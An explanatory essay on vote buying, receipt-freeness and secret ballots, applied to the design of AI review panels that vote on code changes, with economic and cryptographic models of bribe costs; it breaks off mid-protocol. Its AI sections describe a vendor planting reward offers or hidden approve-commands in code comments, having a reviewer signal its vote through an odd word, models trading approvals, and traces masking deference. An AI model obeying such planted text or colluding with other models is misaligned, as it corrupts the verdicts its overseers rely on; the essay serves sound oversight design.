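# When verifiable AI decisions can be bought: vote buying, receipt-freeness and the design of AI oversight

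## Why secret ballots stop vote buying, and what buying an AI decision means

Vote buying is the exchange of money, goods or favours for a vote. The definition used in International IDEA's *Vote Buying* also includes payments for turning out or staying at home (International IDEA is an intergovernmental organisation that advises countries on elections). Most democracies forbid vote buying. They also discourage it by having people vote in secret, because a buyer who cannot find out how someone voted has little reason to pay.

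Companies and researchers now use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to grade other models' answers and review code. Some ask several models the same question and count their answers as votes. People who rely on these systems want records of which model approved what, and why. But an outsider who offered something in exchange for an approval could use the same records to check whether it was given. Few researchers have tested this directly, so much of the argument has to start from what they know about people and about software in general.

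A *buyer* is an outside party that offers something of value for a particular decision. The *decider* is the human or AI that casts the vote or takes the action. The *principal* is the party the decider should act for, such as the public or a company. A *receipt* is evidence that convinces the buyer of how a particular decider decided.

### A contract that needs proof

Schaffer and Schedler (2005), in *What Is Vote Buying?*, compare buying a vote with buying goods in a shop. A shopper can inspect the goods and go to court if the seller cheats, but a candidate who pays for votes can do neither, because the voter delivers later, out of sight, and no court will enforce an illegal bargain. Some of the people who take the money would have supported the candidate anyway. Schaffer and Schedler do not count these payments as purchases, since the candidate gains no extra support.

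A receipt solves most of this. The buyer names the vote and the price, and pays only after the voter has voted and shown the receipt. The voter still has to trust the buyer to pay, but the buyer no longer risks paying people who don't vote as agreed.

Elections once produced public receipts, records that showed how each person had voted. In the Australian colony of Victoria before 1856, a voter wrote his own name and his candidate's on a piece of paper and gave it to the returning officer. The officer asked him to confirm the choice aloud while a clerk wrote it in a poll book. Hirst's *Making Voting Secret* describes elections in pubs where the clerk posted running totals every hour, and voters who did not care about the outcome waited until late afternoon to see which candidate would offer the most drink. Britain voted in much the same way. According to The Gazette's *The Ballot Act 1872*,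 newspapers there could publish the poll book, and a man who voted against his landlord's or employer's wishes risked his home or his job.

William Nicholson, a former mayor of Melbourne, proposed the secret ballot to Victoria's legislature in December 1855. He argued that candidates would stop buying voters food and drink once they could not check whether voters kept their promises. The attorney-general, William Stawell, objected that electors would drink a candidate's grog, promise him their support and then vote against him. Stawell considered this a flaw, but it is also why the secret ballot works against bribery, because a briber has little reason to pay a voter who can safely break a promise.

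Under the "Australian ballot" that came out of this debate, the government printed an official paper with all the candidates' names on it, so that every voter's paper looked alike, and each voter marked the paper alone in a stall. Instructions published in Geelong in 1856 forbade voters to take the paper out of the polling booth. Secrecy was not total, because officials wrote the voter's number from the electoral roll on the back of each paper so that investigators could trace a fraudulent vote. The people counting the votes did not know whose number was whose. Britain adopted the secret ballot in 1872 and almost all US states had it by 1910, according to the National Museum of Australia's *Secret ballot introduced*.

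Vote buyers adapted to the secret ballot. Schaffer and Schedler report voters in the Philippines copying their ballots on carbon paper, voters in Corsica putting a pinhole in one corner, and voters in Italy filming the ballot on their phones. Each method creates a receipt. Other buyers don't need one, because they pay opponents to stay at home, which anyone can check, or pay according to the result. In early twentieth-century France, some handed out half a banknote before the election and the other half only if their candidate won. Sceptics had expected something like this. In January 1831, The Spectator printed an argument that the corrupt voters of Liverpool would sell their votes as readily under the ballot as before, and that the only difference would be who paid first and who had to rely on a promise.

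Some candidates pay voters without being able to check how they vote. *The Puzzling Practice of Paying "Cash for Votes"*, a survey by economists, calls this puzzling because, as the contract view would suggest, the candidate can't enforce the deal. It offers reciprocity as part of the explanation, since people who accept a gift may feel bound to return the favor. Saying that secret ballots "stop" vote buying is therefore a little strong. They remove the buyer's most reliable method but leave less reliable ones, and election data are needed to show how far bribery fell.

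### What a voter can check, and what a buyer can

If votes were public, anyone could audit an election by reading a list, but secret ballots prevent this. *The Secret Ballot*, an explainer from VotingWorks, a non-profit maker of voting machines, gives the example of Randy Wooten, who ran for mayor of Waldenburg, Arkansas, in 2006. Wooten got zero votes but insisted he had voted for himself. Nobody could settle the matter because no record tied him to a ballot.

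Designers of voting systems split "checkable" and "secret" into several narrower properties. The definitions below follow *An Overview of End-to-End Verifiable Voting Systems* (Ali and Murray, 2016). In the examples, a residents' association is choosing a firm to mend the roof, and one of the firms is willing to pay for votes.

| Property | Meaning | At the residents' association |
|---|---|---|
| Individual verifiability | I can check that the count includes my vote | Each slip has a random number, and Alice finds hers on the list of counted slips |
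| Universal verifiability | Anyone can check the count | The secretary tips the slips onto a table and any neighbour may recount them |
| Ballot secrecy | The system does not reveal how anyone voted, provided voters follow the procedure | Everyone folds an identical slip into one box |
| Receipt-freeness | A voter cannot obtain a receipt, even if they want one | Slips carry no numbers and stay in the room, and phones stay outside; Alice can tell the roofer she chose him but cannot show it |
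| Coercion resistance | A voter can appear to obey a buyer's or coercer's instructions and still vote freely | The vote is online and the roofer demands Alice's code; she gives him a dummy that the site accepts and ignores, then votes with the real one |

Ballot secrecy protects voters who want privacy, but receipt-freeness has to hold even when voters would rather sell theirs. Bernhard, Benaloh and colleagues (2017) therefore argue in *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* that encryption alone is not enough, because a voter can always choose to reveal what it hides. Coercion resistance is a stronger requirement. In *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections*, Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson (2005) explain that a buyer who never sees a completed ballot can still pay a voter to abstain, order them to vote at random, or buy their secret key and vote in their place. They propose fake credentials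 as a defence, and Alice's dummy code is a simple version of one.

Trying to provide everything in the table at once creates a problem. Suppose the association wants to reassure people that nobody misread their slips, so it posts each number with the choice beside it, such as "4417, Roofer A". Alice has kept a stub with 4417 on it, so she can check that the secretary recorded her vote correctly. But the stub is also a receipt that she can show to Roofer A, who checks the noticeboard, sees that she voted as agreed and pays her.

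Tuinstra and Benaloh (1994), in *Receipt-Free Secret-Ballot Elections*, found this defect in all earlier verifiable secret-ballot protocols. They also found it in the more general protocols that let several parties compute a public result from private inputs, a category that includes votes among computer programs.

Cryptographers have since found ways to let a voter check her vote without being able to prove to a buyer how she voted. In the systems that Ali and Murray describe, Alice takes home a scrambled copy of her vote. She confirms in the booth that the copy matches her choice, and later confirms that it appears on a public list, but the roofer cannot learn her vote from it. Juels and colleagues point out that a simple encrypted system still allows vote buying, because the buyer can hand the voter a ready-made encrypted ballot and then look for it on the list.

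### Five models and a vendor

In the AI version of this example, the voters are AI models instead of residents. A bank hires a contractor to check every proposed change to its software. The contractor shows each change to a *panel*, a group of AI models that vote on whether to approve it. This panel has five models from different developers, and a change needs three approvals to pass. A vendor that supplies one component of the software wants a particular change approved.

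The vendor is the buyer, the models are the deciders and the bank is the principal. The contractor is the *operator*, the person or firm that runs an AI system and can change its model, inputs or prompt (the instructions the model receives).

Researchers have built most of the parts of this example. Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, had committees of one to six models vote on database queries that other models had written, and accepted a query only if every member called it correct. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) describes a panel with one judge each from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Zhipu AI and Alibaba, and gives three out of five as a typical threshold for such panels. In *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026), four models from different companies reviewed changes to code. The reviewers saw a description of the problem, the full edit and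 the code within 40 lines of it, but could not run tests. All three papers concern how well models judge when nobody is trying to buy the verdict.

### Whom the vendor pays

The simplest way for a vendor to buy a decision is to bribe the contractor, or one employee with access to the system. The contractor could add a line to the prompt saying that this vendor's changes have already passed a security review, or replace a strict model with a lax one. This works even if the models have no motives of their own, because the deal is between people. As with any bribe, the contractor might take the money and do nothing. A copy of the altered prompt, with some proof that the panel ran on it, would serve as the vendor's receipt.

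This route can also do more widespread damage. Transparency International's *Bribes for bias* argues that bribing an individual usually breaks a rule for one party's benefit, whereas bribing a developer to alter an algorithm can change the rule for everyone. The organisation's working paper, *Addressing Corrupt Uses of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives the example of a manipulated system that directs public funds disproportionately to particular regions or constituencies. In the bank's case, the doctored prompt would also get the vendor's next fifty changes approved.

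The vendor could also make the offer to the models themselves, by leaving a comment in the submitted code that promises the reviewer a reward for voting to approve. This could work even if the model doesn't want the reward. A model's output depends on the text it reads, and a model trained on human writing might imitate how people in that writing respond to a bribe. The bank therefore needs to know whether the offer changes the vote, not whether the model wants the reward.

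The evidence so far suggests that crude offers of payment have little effect on AI models. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and decoding letters, and in some runs promised money for each correct answer. The promise made no detectable difference. However, the study measured effort and did not test whether models would betray a principal for money.

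In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, Wang (2026) gave models the role of a senior associate at an audit firm, had them estimate a figure in a client's accounts, and then had someone dispute the estimate without offering new evidence. Some challenges came with a career inducement, either a benefit from the firm or a job with the client. Across twelve model settings, the inducement made the models revise their estimates less, and their responses described it as a threat to independence. In Wang's view, such an agent "has nothing to gain or lose". The models did, however, give way to pressure without an inducement from the partner in charge, from peers and from a reviewer at another firm. These results suggest that a vendor trying to influence a model would do better to pose as a colleague than to offer a bribe.

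Secrecy also works differently on this route. A candidate who cannot check votes stops paying for them. But a vendor loses nothing by typing a promise into a code comment, whether or not a receipt will follow, because a model with no memory of the exchange has no way to collect. Seeing individual votes instead gives the vendor feedback, so it can try ten wordings and keep the one that changed a model's vote.

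The buyer might also be another AI. Suppose one of the five models wrote the change under review, and the panel will review another member's code tomorrow. The two could trade approvals. Ullah and Serwadda ran their committees with and without the model that had written the query, because real deployments may use the same model to write and review. They were concerned with a model's bias towards its own output and did not look for trades.

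A trade requires more than bias. Each model must be able to connect its vote today with its treatment later, through memory or a shared record, and must tend to act in ways that get its own work approved. A log that names each voter would provide that record. Of all the routes, this one comes closest to requiring that the model want something, although "want" may mean only that training rewarded the model when its work passed review.

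### What the vendor gets to see

The vendor will nearly always learn what *action* the panel's vote led to, because it can see whether the change goes live. That is enough for some bargains. A vendor that has bribed the contractor can hold back payment until the change goes live, as the French candidates held back the second half of the banknote, and hiding the individual votes will not prevent this.

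How much the action reveals about a single model's *vote* depends on the voting rule. Under a rule of unanimity, like the one Ullah and Serwadda used, an approval tells the vendor that every model voted yes. It amounts to a full set of receipts. Bernhard and colleagues note the same leak in ordinary elections, where a unanimous result exposes everyone. (Unanimity does force the vendor to win over all five models, which is some compensation.)

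The bank's three-out-of-five rule reveals less about how each model voted. Five models can vote in 32 different patterns, of which 16 lead to approval, and any given model voted yes in 11 of those 16. If the vendor thought all the patterns equally likely beforehand, learning of the approval raises its confidence that a particular model voted yes from 50% to about 69%, which is a weak basis for paying someone. If the contractor also publishes the tally, that figure becomes 100% after a 5–0 result and 60% after a 3–2 result. Publishing the votes by name shows the vendor exactly how each model voted.

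System designers can treat a model's *reasoning trace*, the text it writes while working towards a decision, as a separate record from its vote. Belotti and colleagues note that a model's internal reasoning does not appear in its final output. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, three models judged each case independently and wrote down their rationales. Another model then read their labels and rationales, with the judges' identities masked, and made the final ruling.

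A trace could still serve as a receipt even if names were masked. Bernhard and colleagues describe the "Italian attack", in which a coercer assigns each voter a distinctive pattern of choices on a long ballot, then looks for those patterns among the published ballots. A page of free text has far more room for such a signal. In its hidden comment, the vendor could ask the reviewer to use an odd word in its rationale, which would serve the same purpose as the Corsican voter's pinhole.

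The bank may learn less from the reasoning trace than the vendor, who only has to search it for a word. Wang cites research in which flawed justifications in a model's written reasoning concealed its deference to a user, so a trace that reads like honest engineering judgement does not rule out a bought vote.

### Buying a decision and gaming it

The vendor could also tamper with the submission rather than with the contractor or the models. The reviewers in *When Policies Change Probabilities* saw only the code within 40 lines of an edit. A vendor who knew of such a limit could write an edit that looks harmless alongside the nearby code but causes damage through code further away. Transparency International describes a medical version, in which a doctor changes a few pixels of an image so that an AI system labels a harmless mole as cancerous. The doctor can then prescribe expensive treatment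 without having paid the system or its operator.

This is gaming, because the decider applies its usual standards to a misleading case, whereas a bought decider departs from those standards. A comment in a submission that falsely reports successful tests is gaming, while one that offers a reward for approval is an attempted purchase. A hidden command to approve the change also counts as gaming because it offers nothing of value, even though it steers the model without lying about the code.

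The distinction matters because ballot secrecy does little against gaming. The vendor benefits once the change goes live, so it needs no proof of how anyone voted. Outside scrutiny might help more, and Transparency International also recommends it against bribed operators, arguing that secret code and data make deliberate abuse hard to detect. But if the bank opened everything to outsiders, including prompts, votes and traces, the vendor could read it too.

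## Economic models of what a decision costs to buy

Economists can quantify what the vendor gains from reading the panel's votes. They model a bribe as a contract that pays out when a particular piece of evidence appears, and calculate the smallest payment the decider would accept.

### What weak evidence costs the buyer

Suppose the decider loses an amount c by doing what the buyer wants. This loss could be the risk of losing a job, a bad conscience, or harm to the decider from the decision itself. The buyer promises to pay b if a certain piece of evidence appears, which happens with probability q1 if the decider complies and q0 otherwise.

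A decider who complies can expect q1·b − c, and one who refuses can expect q0·b. Complying is worthwhile only if

b ≥ c / (q1 − q0)

The buyer hands over the money only when the evidence appears. At the lowest payment that works, its expected outlay is therefore

q1·c / (q1 − q0)

With a perfect receipt, q1 is 1 and q0 is 0, so the buyer pays c. With weaker evidence, a decider who refuses may still be paid, so the buyer has to offer more to make complying worthwhile. Dividing the top and bottom of the second formula by q1 gives c / (1 − q0/q1), so for a given c the expected outlay depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. Evidence that appears one time in a hundred after the decider complies, and never after a refusal, therefore gives the same expected outlay as a perfect receipt, although the promised payment must be a hundred times c.

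On the bank's panel of five, a change needs three approvals. The vendor bribes one member, for whom voting yes costs 10, and each of the other four approves with probability one half, independently of the rest. If the contractor publishes only the result, the vendor can pay only when the change passes. If the bribed member votes yes, the change passes when at least two of the other four approve, which happens 11 times in 16. If the member votes no, at least three of the other four must approve, which happens 5 times in 16. Voting yes therefore raises the member's chance of being paid by 6/16, so the payment must be 10 ÷ (6/16), or 26.67. The table compares this with other ways of publishing the vote.

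| What the contractor publishes | When the vendor pays | Payment | Chance of paying | Expected outlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each vote by name | The member votes yes | 10 | 100% | 10 |
| The result only | The change passes | 26.67 | 69% | 18.33 |
| The exact tally | The change passes 4–1 or 5–0 | 40 | 31% | 12.50 |
| The exact tally | The change passes 5–0 | 160 | 6% | 10 |

Hiding everything except the outcome nearly doubles what the vendor must pay. Publishing the tally removes that increase, because a 5–0 tally proves that the member complied. The vendor can offer a large prize that it pays only if the tally is 5–0, and spend no more on average than if it had seen every vote.

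The vendor wants the change to pass, and the bribe only raises the chance of that from 5/16 to 11/16. Paying 10 for the vote is therefore worthwhile only if the vendor would gain more than 26.67 from the change. If the vendor sees only the result, it would have to gain more than 48.89. Secrecy therefore deters vendors who would gain between these two amounts, and makes those who would gain more pay more for the vote.

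These figures assume that the vendor bribes one member and the others vote as they would have anyway. They also assume that the member is risk neutral, so a one-in-sixteen chance of 160 is worth as much to them as 10 in cash. A more cautious person would want a bigger prize. Finally, they assume that the member trusts the vendor to pay, and a promise of 160 may be harder to trust than a promise of 10.

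The formula applies better to the contractor's staff than to the models. There may be no payment that works on models like those in Wang's audit experiment, where career inducements backfired. For staff, the formula is discouraging because it implies that a vendor can pay less to pass a worse change. An honest panel is less likely to pass a bad change, so a pass is a better receipt, meaning stronger evidence that the employee rigged the panel. Suppose it costs an employee 10 to rig the whole panel so that a change is certain to pass. If an honest panel would pass the change half the time, a vendor who sees only the result has to pay 20. If an honest panel would pass it one time in a hundred, the price falls to 10.10.

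### Paying only for the deciding vote

Dal Bó (2007) showed in *Bribing Voters* that bribing a whole majority can cost almost nothing if the buyer can pay more for a vote that decides the result than for one that doesn't.

A 2004 working version of the paper has an example with three neighbours who jointly own a green space. A developer wants to buy it cheaply and cover it with houses, and needs two of the three votes. Say the sale would cost each neighbour 1,000. The developer offers each of them a penny for voting yes, and a further 1,000 if their vote turns out to be decisive, meaning that exactly one other neighbour also voted yes. Here is how things look to one neighbour:

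| How many of the other two vote yes | Her result if she votes no | Her result if she votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.01 |
| One | 0 | −1,000 + 1,000 + 0.01 = 0.01 |
| Both | −1,000 | −1,000 + 0.01 = −999.99 |

Each neighbour is a penny better off voting yes, whatever the others do, so all three vote yes and the sale passes 3–0. No single vote was decisive, and the developer pays three pennies for a decision that costs the neighbours 3,000. A single owner would have held out for 1,000. The neighbours can't prevent this by promising each other to vote no, because each would still gain a penny by breaking the promise.

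The trick works for committees of any size and any voting rule except unanimity. Under unanimity every yes vote is decisive, so the developer would have to pay all three neighbours in full.

Secrecy also defeats the strategy of paying extra for the deciding vote. If the developer sees only the result, it can't tell which votes were decisive. It has to promise two neighbours slightly more than 1,000 each if the sale goes through, so its cost rises from pennies to about 2,000. But Dal Bó finds that a developer who can see the votes and offers a flat price for each yes also pays about 2,000. In this model, secrecy hurts only buyers who would have thought of paying extra for the deciding vote.

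Publishing the tally without names falls in between. Dal Bó's longer Oxford version (2000) proves that a buyer who sees only the tally can't capture a committee of three for free. Some schemes might work on larger committees, but they require every voter to know all the bribes and follow a complicated chain of reasoning, and they can fail if voters choose at random.

The developer promises large sums that it never expects to pay, so the neighbours may not believe its offers. Dal Bó considers neighbours who know all the offers and believe them only if the total is less than the developer's profit from the sale. The developer can still win for almost nothing as long as that profit exceeds the combined losses of some pair of neighbours. A buyer would normally want to hide how much it stands to gain, but here the developer saves money if the neighbours think its profit is large.

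*Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* assumes that the members a buyer bribes coordinate against it and settle on whichever stable pattern of voting suits them best. The buyer can no longer get the decision for free, but it still benefits from bribing more members than it needs, because each one is then less likely to cast the deciding vote and so accepts a smaller bribe.

All of this assumes that members care about the result but not about how they themselves vote. A legislator whose constituents read the voting record has reason to care about both. In a committee of three, let θ be each member's loss if the proposal passes, and η the additional loss from being removed from office over it. With public votes, η falls only on members who voted yes, and the buyer pays the smaller of 2(θ + η) and 3η. With secret votes, constituents can only blame the whole committee, and the buyer pays 2(θ + η). If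 θ is 10 and η is 1, capture costs 3 with public votes and 22 with secret ones. If η is 30, it costs 80 either way. Public votes then make capture no cheaper, and they let constituents remove the members who sold their votes. Dal Bó therefore favours secrecy unless members answer to well-informed people who can punish them severely. For an AI model, the closest equivalent to η is the chance that its operator will drop or retrain it after a bad vote, if that prospect affects how it votes at all.

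Committees can also protect themselves by changing the voting rule. In Dal Bó's model, members hear the offers and then vote in secret on whether to require unanimity, so a buyer can never capture the committee for free. In a committee of five where each member would lose 10, the buyer's cost is about 10 if switching to unanimity takes all five votes, 30 if it takes three, and 50 if any one member can force the switch. But a member who can force unanimity can also block every proposal, including good ones.

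### Two buyers

Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky (2008), in *Vote Buying: General Elections*, found that whether a rival buyer pushes the price up depends on what the buyers are paying for. In their model, two parties take turns raising their bids until neither wants to continue. In one version, a party buys votes outright and pays for them whether or not it wins. In the other, it makes campaign promises, which it has to keep only if it wins, and voters remain free to vote as they like.

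In one of their examples, two parties, X and Y, bid in whole units for the votes of three voters. The first voter prefers X by 3.1 units, the second prefers X by 2.1, and the third prefers Y by 5.1. Winning is worth 2.2 units to X and 4.2 to Y. If neither party bids, X wins 2–1.

With campaign promises, Y has to win over the second voter and offers 3. X replies with 1, Y raises its offer to 4, and X raises its own to 2. Y would now have to promise 5, which is more than winning is worth to Y, so Y gives up. X wins and owes the second voter 2.

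When the parties can buy votes outright, Y offers 1 per vote. X knows that Y can outbid it, so X does not bid. Y buys two votes for a total of 2 and wins, even though most voters prefer X. If the parties could bid in smaller units, such as pennies, Y would pay correspondingly less.

Competition fails when parties buy votes outright because the losing party has still spent its money, so the weaker party doesn't bid at all. If parties compete with promises instead, the loser pays nothing, so the weaker party keeps promising and drives up the price. Voters' own preferences also affect who wins when parties compete with promises, but not when they buy votes outright.

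To buy votes outright, a buyer needs either a receipt or control of the vote. Payment on a campaign promise depends only on who wins, so a secret ballot would push buyers towards campaign promises, the more expensive kind of competition. The result for outright purchases assumes that sellers ignore the chance of casting the deciding vote, which is reasonable in a general election but less so on the bank's panel, where one vote decides the result three times in eight.

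### What the principal gains from seeing votes

The bank has its own reasons for wanting to see how each member voted. Seidmann (2009), in *A Theory of Voting Patterns and Performance in Private and Public Committees*, considers whether an organisation should make its committees public when outsiders reward members for representing their interests. If the committee is choosing between two options, as the bank's panel does, a private committee serves the organisation's goals better than either a public one or a committee member picked at random. When the outsiders are symmetric, they do best with a public committee.

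Other models are more favorable to public voting. In *Public versus Secret Voting in Committees*, Mattozzi and Nakaguma model committee members who differ in competence and bias and care about their careers. Public voting restrains the biases of competent members, while secret voting restrains those of incompetent ones. Public voting leads to better decisions when the bias is large; otherwise, secret voting does. They also report experiments that fit the theory.

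The principal can lose from seeing votes even when nobody offers bribes. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) distinguishes seeing what an expert did from seeing how it turned out. Its numerical example is abstract but translates easily into code review.

Suppose half of all reviewers are skilled and half of all code changes contain a flaw. A skilled reviewer always spots a flaw when there is one, but has to guess when there isn't. An unskilled reviewer always guesses. Nobody, including the reviewers themselves, knows who is skilled, and every reviewer wants to look skilled.

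If the bank sees the verdicts and later learns the truth, a reviewer is better off reporting a flaw even when they believe a change is sound. Missing a real flaw proves that the reviewer is unskilled, while a false alarm proves nothing about skill. The verdicts therefore stop carrying information, and the bank gets the right answer half the time.

If the bank learns only whether each verdict was right, reviewers look best by reporting what they think. They are then right five times in eight. The bank also learns something about their skill, since a reviewer whose verdict is right has a 60% chance of being skilled, compared with 40% for one whose verdict is wrong.

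Prat assumes that the principal can't tie pay to results. An AI reviewer has no career to protect, but a developer could create the same incentive by rewarding it for verdicts that looked skilled. Fox and Van Weelden show in *Costly transparency* that watching outcomes can also leave the principal worse off when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. Code review is a likely case, because a bank loses far more from letting in a security hole than from rejecting a harmless change.

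### When totals give votes away

Every vote in these examples counts equally. In a DAO, an organisation run by votes recorded on a blockchain, a member's voting weight usually depends on how many of the DAO's tokens they hold. *B-Privacy* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2025) shows that unequal weights make it much harder to keep votes secret.

This comparison covers four ways of publishing a vote's result. Full disclosure shows how everyone voted. A raw tally gives the total weight behind each option, and a noised tally gives the same totals with random error added. The fourth publishes only the winner.

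An attacker can use a raw tally to work out how members voted in two ways. The first is to look for large holders, known as "whales". If only 30 units of weight went against a proposal, a member with 40 units can't have opposed it. The attacker can then subtract that member's weight from the total and look for the next whale. The second is to search for the combination of members whose weights add up to the published total. If three members have weights of 1, 1.1 and 1.3, and the tally is 2.3 in favour and 1.1 against, only the second member can have voted against. Token weights often run to 18 decimal places, so two combinations almost never give the same total by chance.

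DAOs today publish individual votes, at least once voting closes. Breckenridge and colleagues could therefore treat past votes as secret, try to work them out from the totals, and check their answers against the published votes. They did this for 3,844 proposals in 31 DAOs, using votes cast between September 2020 and February 2025. They identified at least one vote with certainty on 81.0% of the proposals and every vote on 29.2%. On proposals where they identified at least one vote, they recovered on average 41.6% of the ballots, which carried 85.1% of the voting weight.

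Votes were most exposed in small electorates. Of the 878 proposals with 45 or fewer voters, the attack recovered every vote on 791. It fell short on the other 87 only because members with identical weights had voted differently. In larger DAOs, exposure depended heavily on how concentrated the tokens were. When the winning margin was over 90%, looking for large token holders (whales) exposed 88.0% of the voting weight in Arbitrum and 38.1% in Aavegotchi, although Arbitrum had about ten times as many voters.

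### Adding noise to the tally

Breckenridge and colleagues set up a bribery game to find out what this exposure is worth to a buyer. The buyer wants a proposal to pass, and first promises each voter a sum and states which published results will trigger payment. Voters know their own preferences but only roughly know other people's. They all vote at the same time, each choosing the vote with the highest expected payoff. The buyer then reads the published result and makes any payments it triggers.

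Let U be a voter's loss if the proposal passes, and Δ the amount by which their vote changes its chance of passing. The voter's expected loss from voting yes is then Δ·U, which takes the place of c in the earlier formula, so the bribe has to be at least

Δ·U / (q1 − q0)

Under full disclosure, q1 − q0 is 1 and a bribe of Δ·U is enough. If the system publishes only the winner, q1 − q0 equals Δ and the bribe must cover all of U, as it did for Dal Bó's developer once the votes were secret. On the bank's panel, Δ is 3/8, so a member who would lose 26.67 if the change passed has an expected loss of 10 from voting for it. The formula then gives the same payments as before, 10 when the votes are public and 26.67 when only the result is published.

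The "B-privacy" of a voting system is the smallest total a buyer must promise in bribes to reach a chosen probability of success. This may be much more than the buyer expects to pay. For the bank's panel, the total is 26.67 whether the contractor publishes the exact tally or only the result. Publishing the tally therefore doesn't help the buyer by this measure, but measured by expected payment, it is as bad as publishing every name.

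Publishing only the winner protects voters best, but it hides the margin and turnout, which people use to judge whether a vote was fair. Breckenridge and colleagues suggest adding random noise to the totals instead. Noise could make the losing side appear to have won, so the system also publishes the true winner. In their main tests, the error stayed within 10% of the total voting weight 95% of the time.

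Announcing the winner still helps the buyer, because it reveals any vote that decided the result. For other votes, the buyer has to guess from the noisy total. The noise hides small holders' votes but not those of large holders, which shift the total noticeably.

Breckenridge and colleagues tested this method by simulating bribery on 3,582 two-option proposals in 30 DAOs. They had no real bribes to study, so they inferred voters' preferences from past votes and assumed that about 84% would vote the same way again if nobody bribed them. They then calculated the bribes needed for a 90% chance of reversing the historical result. Compared with full disclosure, publishing noised totals raised the necessary bribes by a factor of 1.5 on average, and publishing only the winner raised them by a factor of 2.9.

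The gains were much larger on the 649 proposals where at least five voters would have had to switch sides to change the result. On those proposals, noised totals multiplied the cost by 4.1, and publishing only the winner multiplied it by 14.2. The figures for noised totals are conservative because they come from an upper limit on what the buyer could learn.

Most of the proposals didn't meet that condition. If one member holds over half the voting weight, the result always matches that member's vote, so publishing it in any form reveals the vote. This was true of nearly all two-option proposals in a DAO called Balancer. Buyers also concentrate on large holders. In one proposal with 452 voters, the simulated buyer bribed only 29 under full disclosure, and fewer when it could see less. More noise helped up to about the 10% level, but little beyond that. For many DAOs, distributing tokens more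 evenly would therefore reduce bribery more than hiding the votes would.

### A panel of five

The 4.1-fold gain doesn't carry over to the bank's panel. Three members switching sides would reverse even a 5–0 approval. A panel with equal votes and simple majority rule needs at least nine members before reversing any result takes five of them.

Noise also works badly with so few votes. Each vote is 20% of the total, so an error within 10% usually disappears when the vendor rounds to the nearest whole number. The vendor could promise the bribed member about 318 if the published figure in favour reaches 5, and would expect to pay 10.03, barely more than with no noise. Enough noise to hide a single vote would make the tally nearly useless to the bank.

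The contractor can at least give the models equal weights. If it weighted each model by its past accuracy, say 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.79 and 0.73, and published a total of 2.52 in favour, the vendor could work out that the first, second and fifth models had approved, since no other combination gives that total. With equal weights, a 3–2 result doesn't show which models were in the majority.

Publishing only the result is the strongest of these options for a single decision, but it weakens when the same vendor submits many changes. Suppose each of five honest models would approve half of a vendor's changes, and an employee of the contractor could replace one of them with a model that always approves that vendor's changes. Making the swap would cost the employee 10. If the vendor has only one change to submit, the swap raises its chance of approval from 1/2 to 11/16. Approval is therefore weak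 evidence of the swap, and a vendor that pays on approval has an expected outlay of 36.67. If the vendor has fifty changes to submit, it can offer to pay once at least thirty have gone live. That happens about 93% of the time with the swap and 10% of the time without it, so the expected outlay falls to 11.22.

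## Cryptographic voting that leaves no proof for a buyer

The prices in the last section assume that the vendor learns only what the contractor publishes. If a bribed member can give the vendor their own evidence of how they voted, the vendor can buy the vote for 10, as under full disclosure. Since the 1990s, cryptographers have tried to design voting systems that give voters no such evidence but still let the public check the count.

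### The random number in an encrypted vote

With public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message using a published key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. An online election can therefore post every encrypted vote on a public board, where voters can check that theirs arrived. The encryption has to include a random number, because otherwise anyone could encrypt "Roofer A" and "Roofer B" with the published key and see which result matched Alice's entry.

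Keeler and Smyth (2026), in *Secrecy and Verifiability*, give an example with numbers small enough to check by hand. Every result is the remainder after dividing by 23. The private key is 6, and the published key is 8, which is the remainder of 5⁶. Alice votes for candidate 2, and her software picks 3 as the random number. It then posts two numbers:

- 5³, which leaves 10
- 5² × 8³, which leaves 12

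An outsider who sees only (10, 12) must find the random number or the private key to read the vote. That is easy with numbers this small but infeasible with numbers as large as those in real systems.

Alice, however, can use her random number as a receipt. She tells a buyer that she voted for candidate 2 with the random number 3, and he repeats the two sums and finds the same pair on the board. She can't lie to him, because no other random number available to her software gives 10, and a vote for candidate 1 with the number 3 would have given 7 instead of 12.

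Hirt and Sako (2000) explain in *Efficient Receipt-Free Voting Based on Homomorphic Encryption* that most classical voting schemes let voters obtain a receipt, which is proof of how they voted. Tuinstra and Benaloh identified this problem in 1994 and proposed two protocols to solve it. In the first, a single authority learned how everyone voted. The second split each vote among several authorities, but Hirt and Sako showed that it still allowed receipts.

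In that second protocol, Alice proves that her vote is valid by submitting a series of paired votes and answering random challenges about them. Each pair holds a yes and a no, in an order she is supposed to choose at random. To make a receipt, she instead takes the order from the hash of a phrase (a string of digits that a standard function computes from the phrase) and gives the phrase to the buyer. If her answers to the challenges all fit the hash, her real vote almost certainly fits it too. After 20 challenges, the chance of a false receipt is less than one in a million.

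Some encryption methods let people lie afterwards about what they encrypted. Hirt and Sako note that this helps a voter who wants to deceive a coercer, but doesn't stop a voter who wants to sell her vote, because she can choose to encrypt it in a way that she can't lie about later.

On the bank's panel, the contractor's software would encrypt the models' votes. An employee could keep the random numbers and sell receipts for all five models.

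### What the buyer must not see

Better encryption alone can't solve this. Hirt and Sako point out that if the buyer can tap every channel between Alice and the election authorities, her secret key and random numbers are a receipt, because he can rerun her software with them and check that it produces the messages he saw. She could fool him only if the same messages were also consistent with a different vote, and then nobody could tell from the public record which vote to count.

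Benoît Chevallier-Mames and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, no voting system can be both universally verifiable and receipt-free unless voters have some private channel.

A polling booth provides one, and Tuinstra and Benaloh assumed something like it. Hirt and Sako assume less. In their scheme, the authorities can send Alice messages that nobody else can intercept and that she can't prove she received. A yes-or-no vote works as follows:

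1. The authorities post an encrypted yes and an encrypted no, and everyone knows which is which.
2. The first authority re-encrypts both so that they look different, shuffles them, and proves publicly that it changed neither vote. The other authorities do the same in turn.
3. Each authority tells Alice privately how it ordered the pair.
4. Alice works out which of the final two is the yes, and publicly points to the one she wants.
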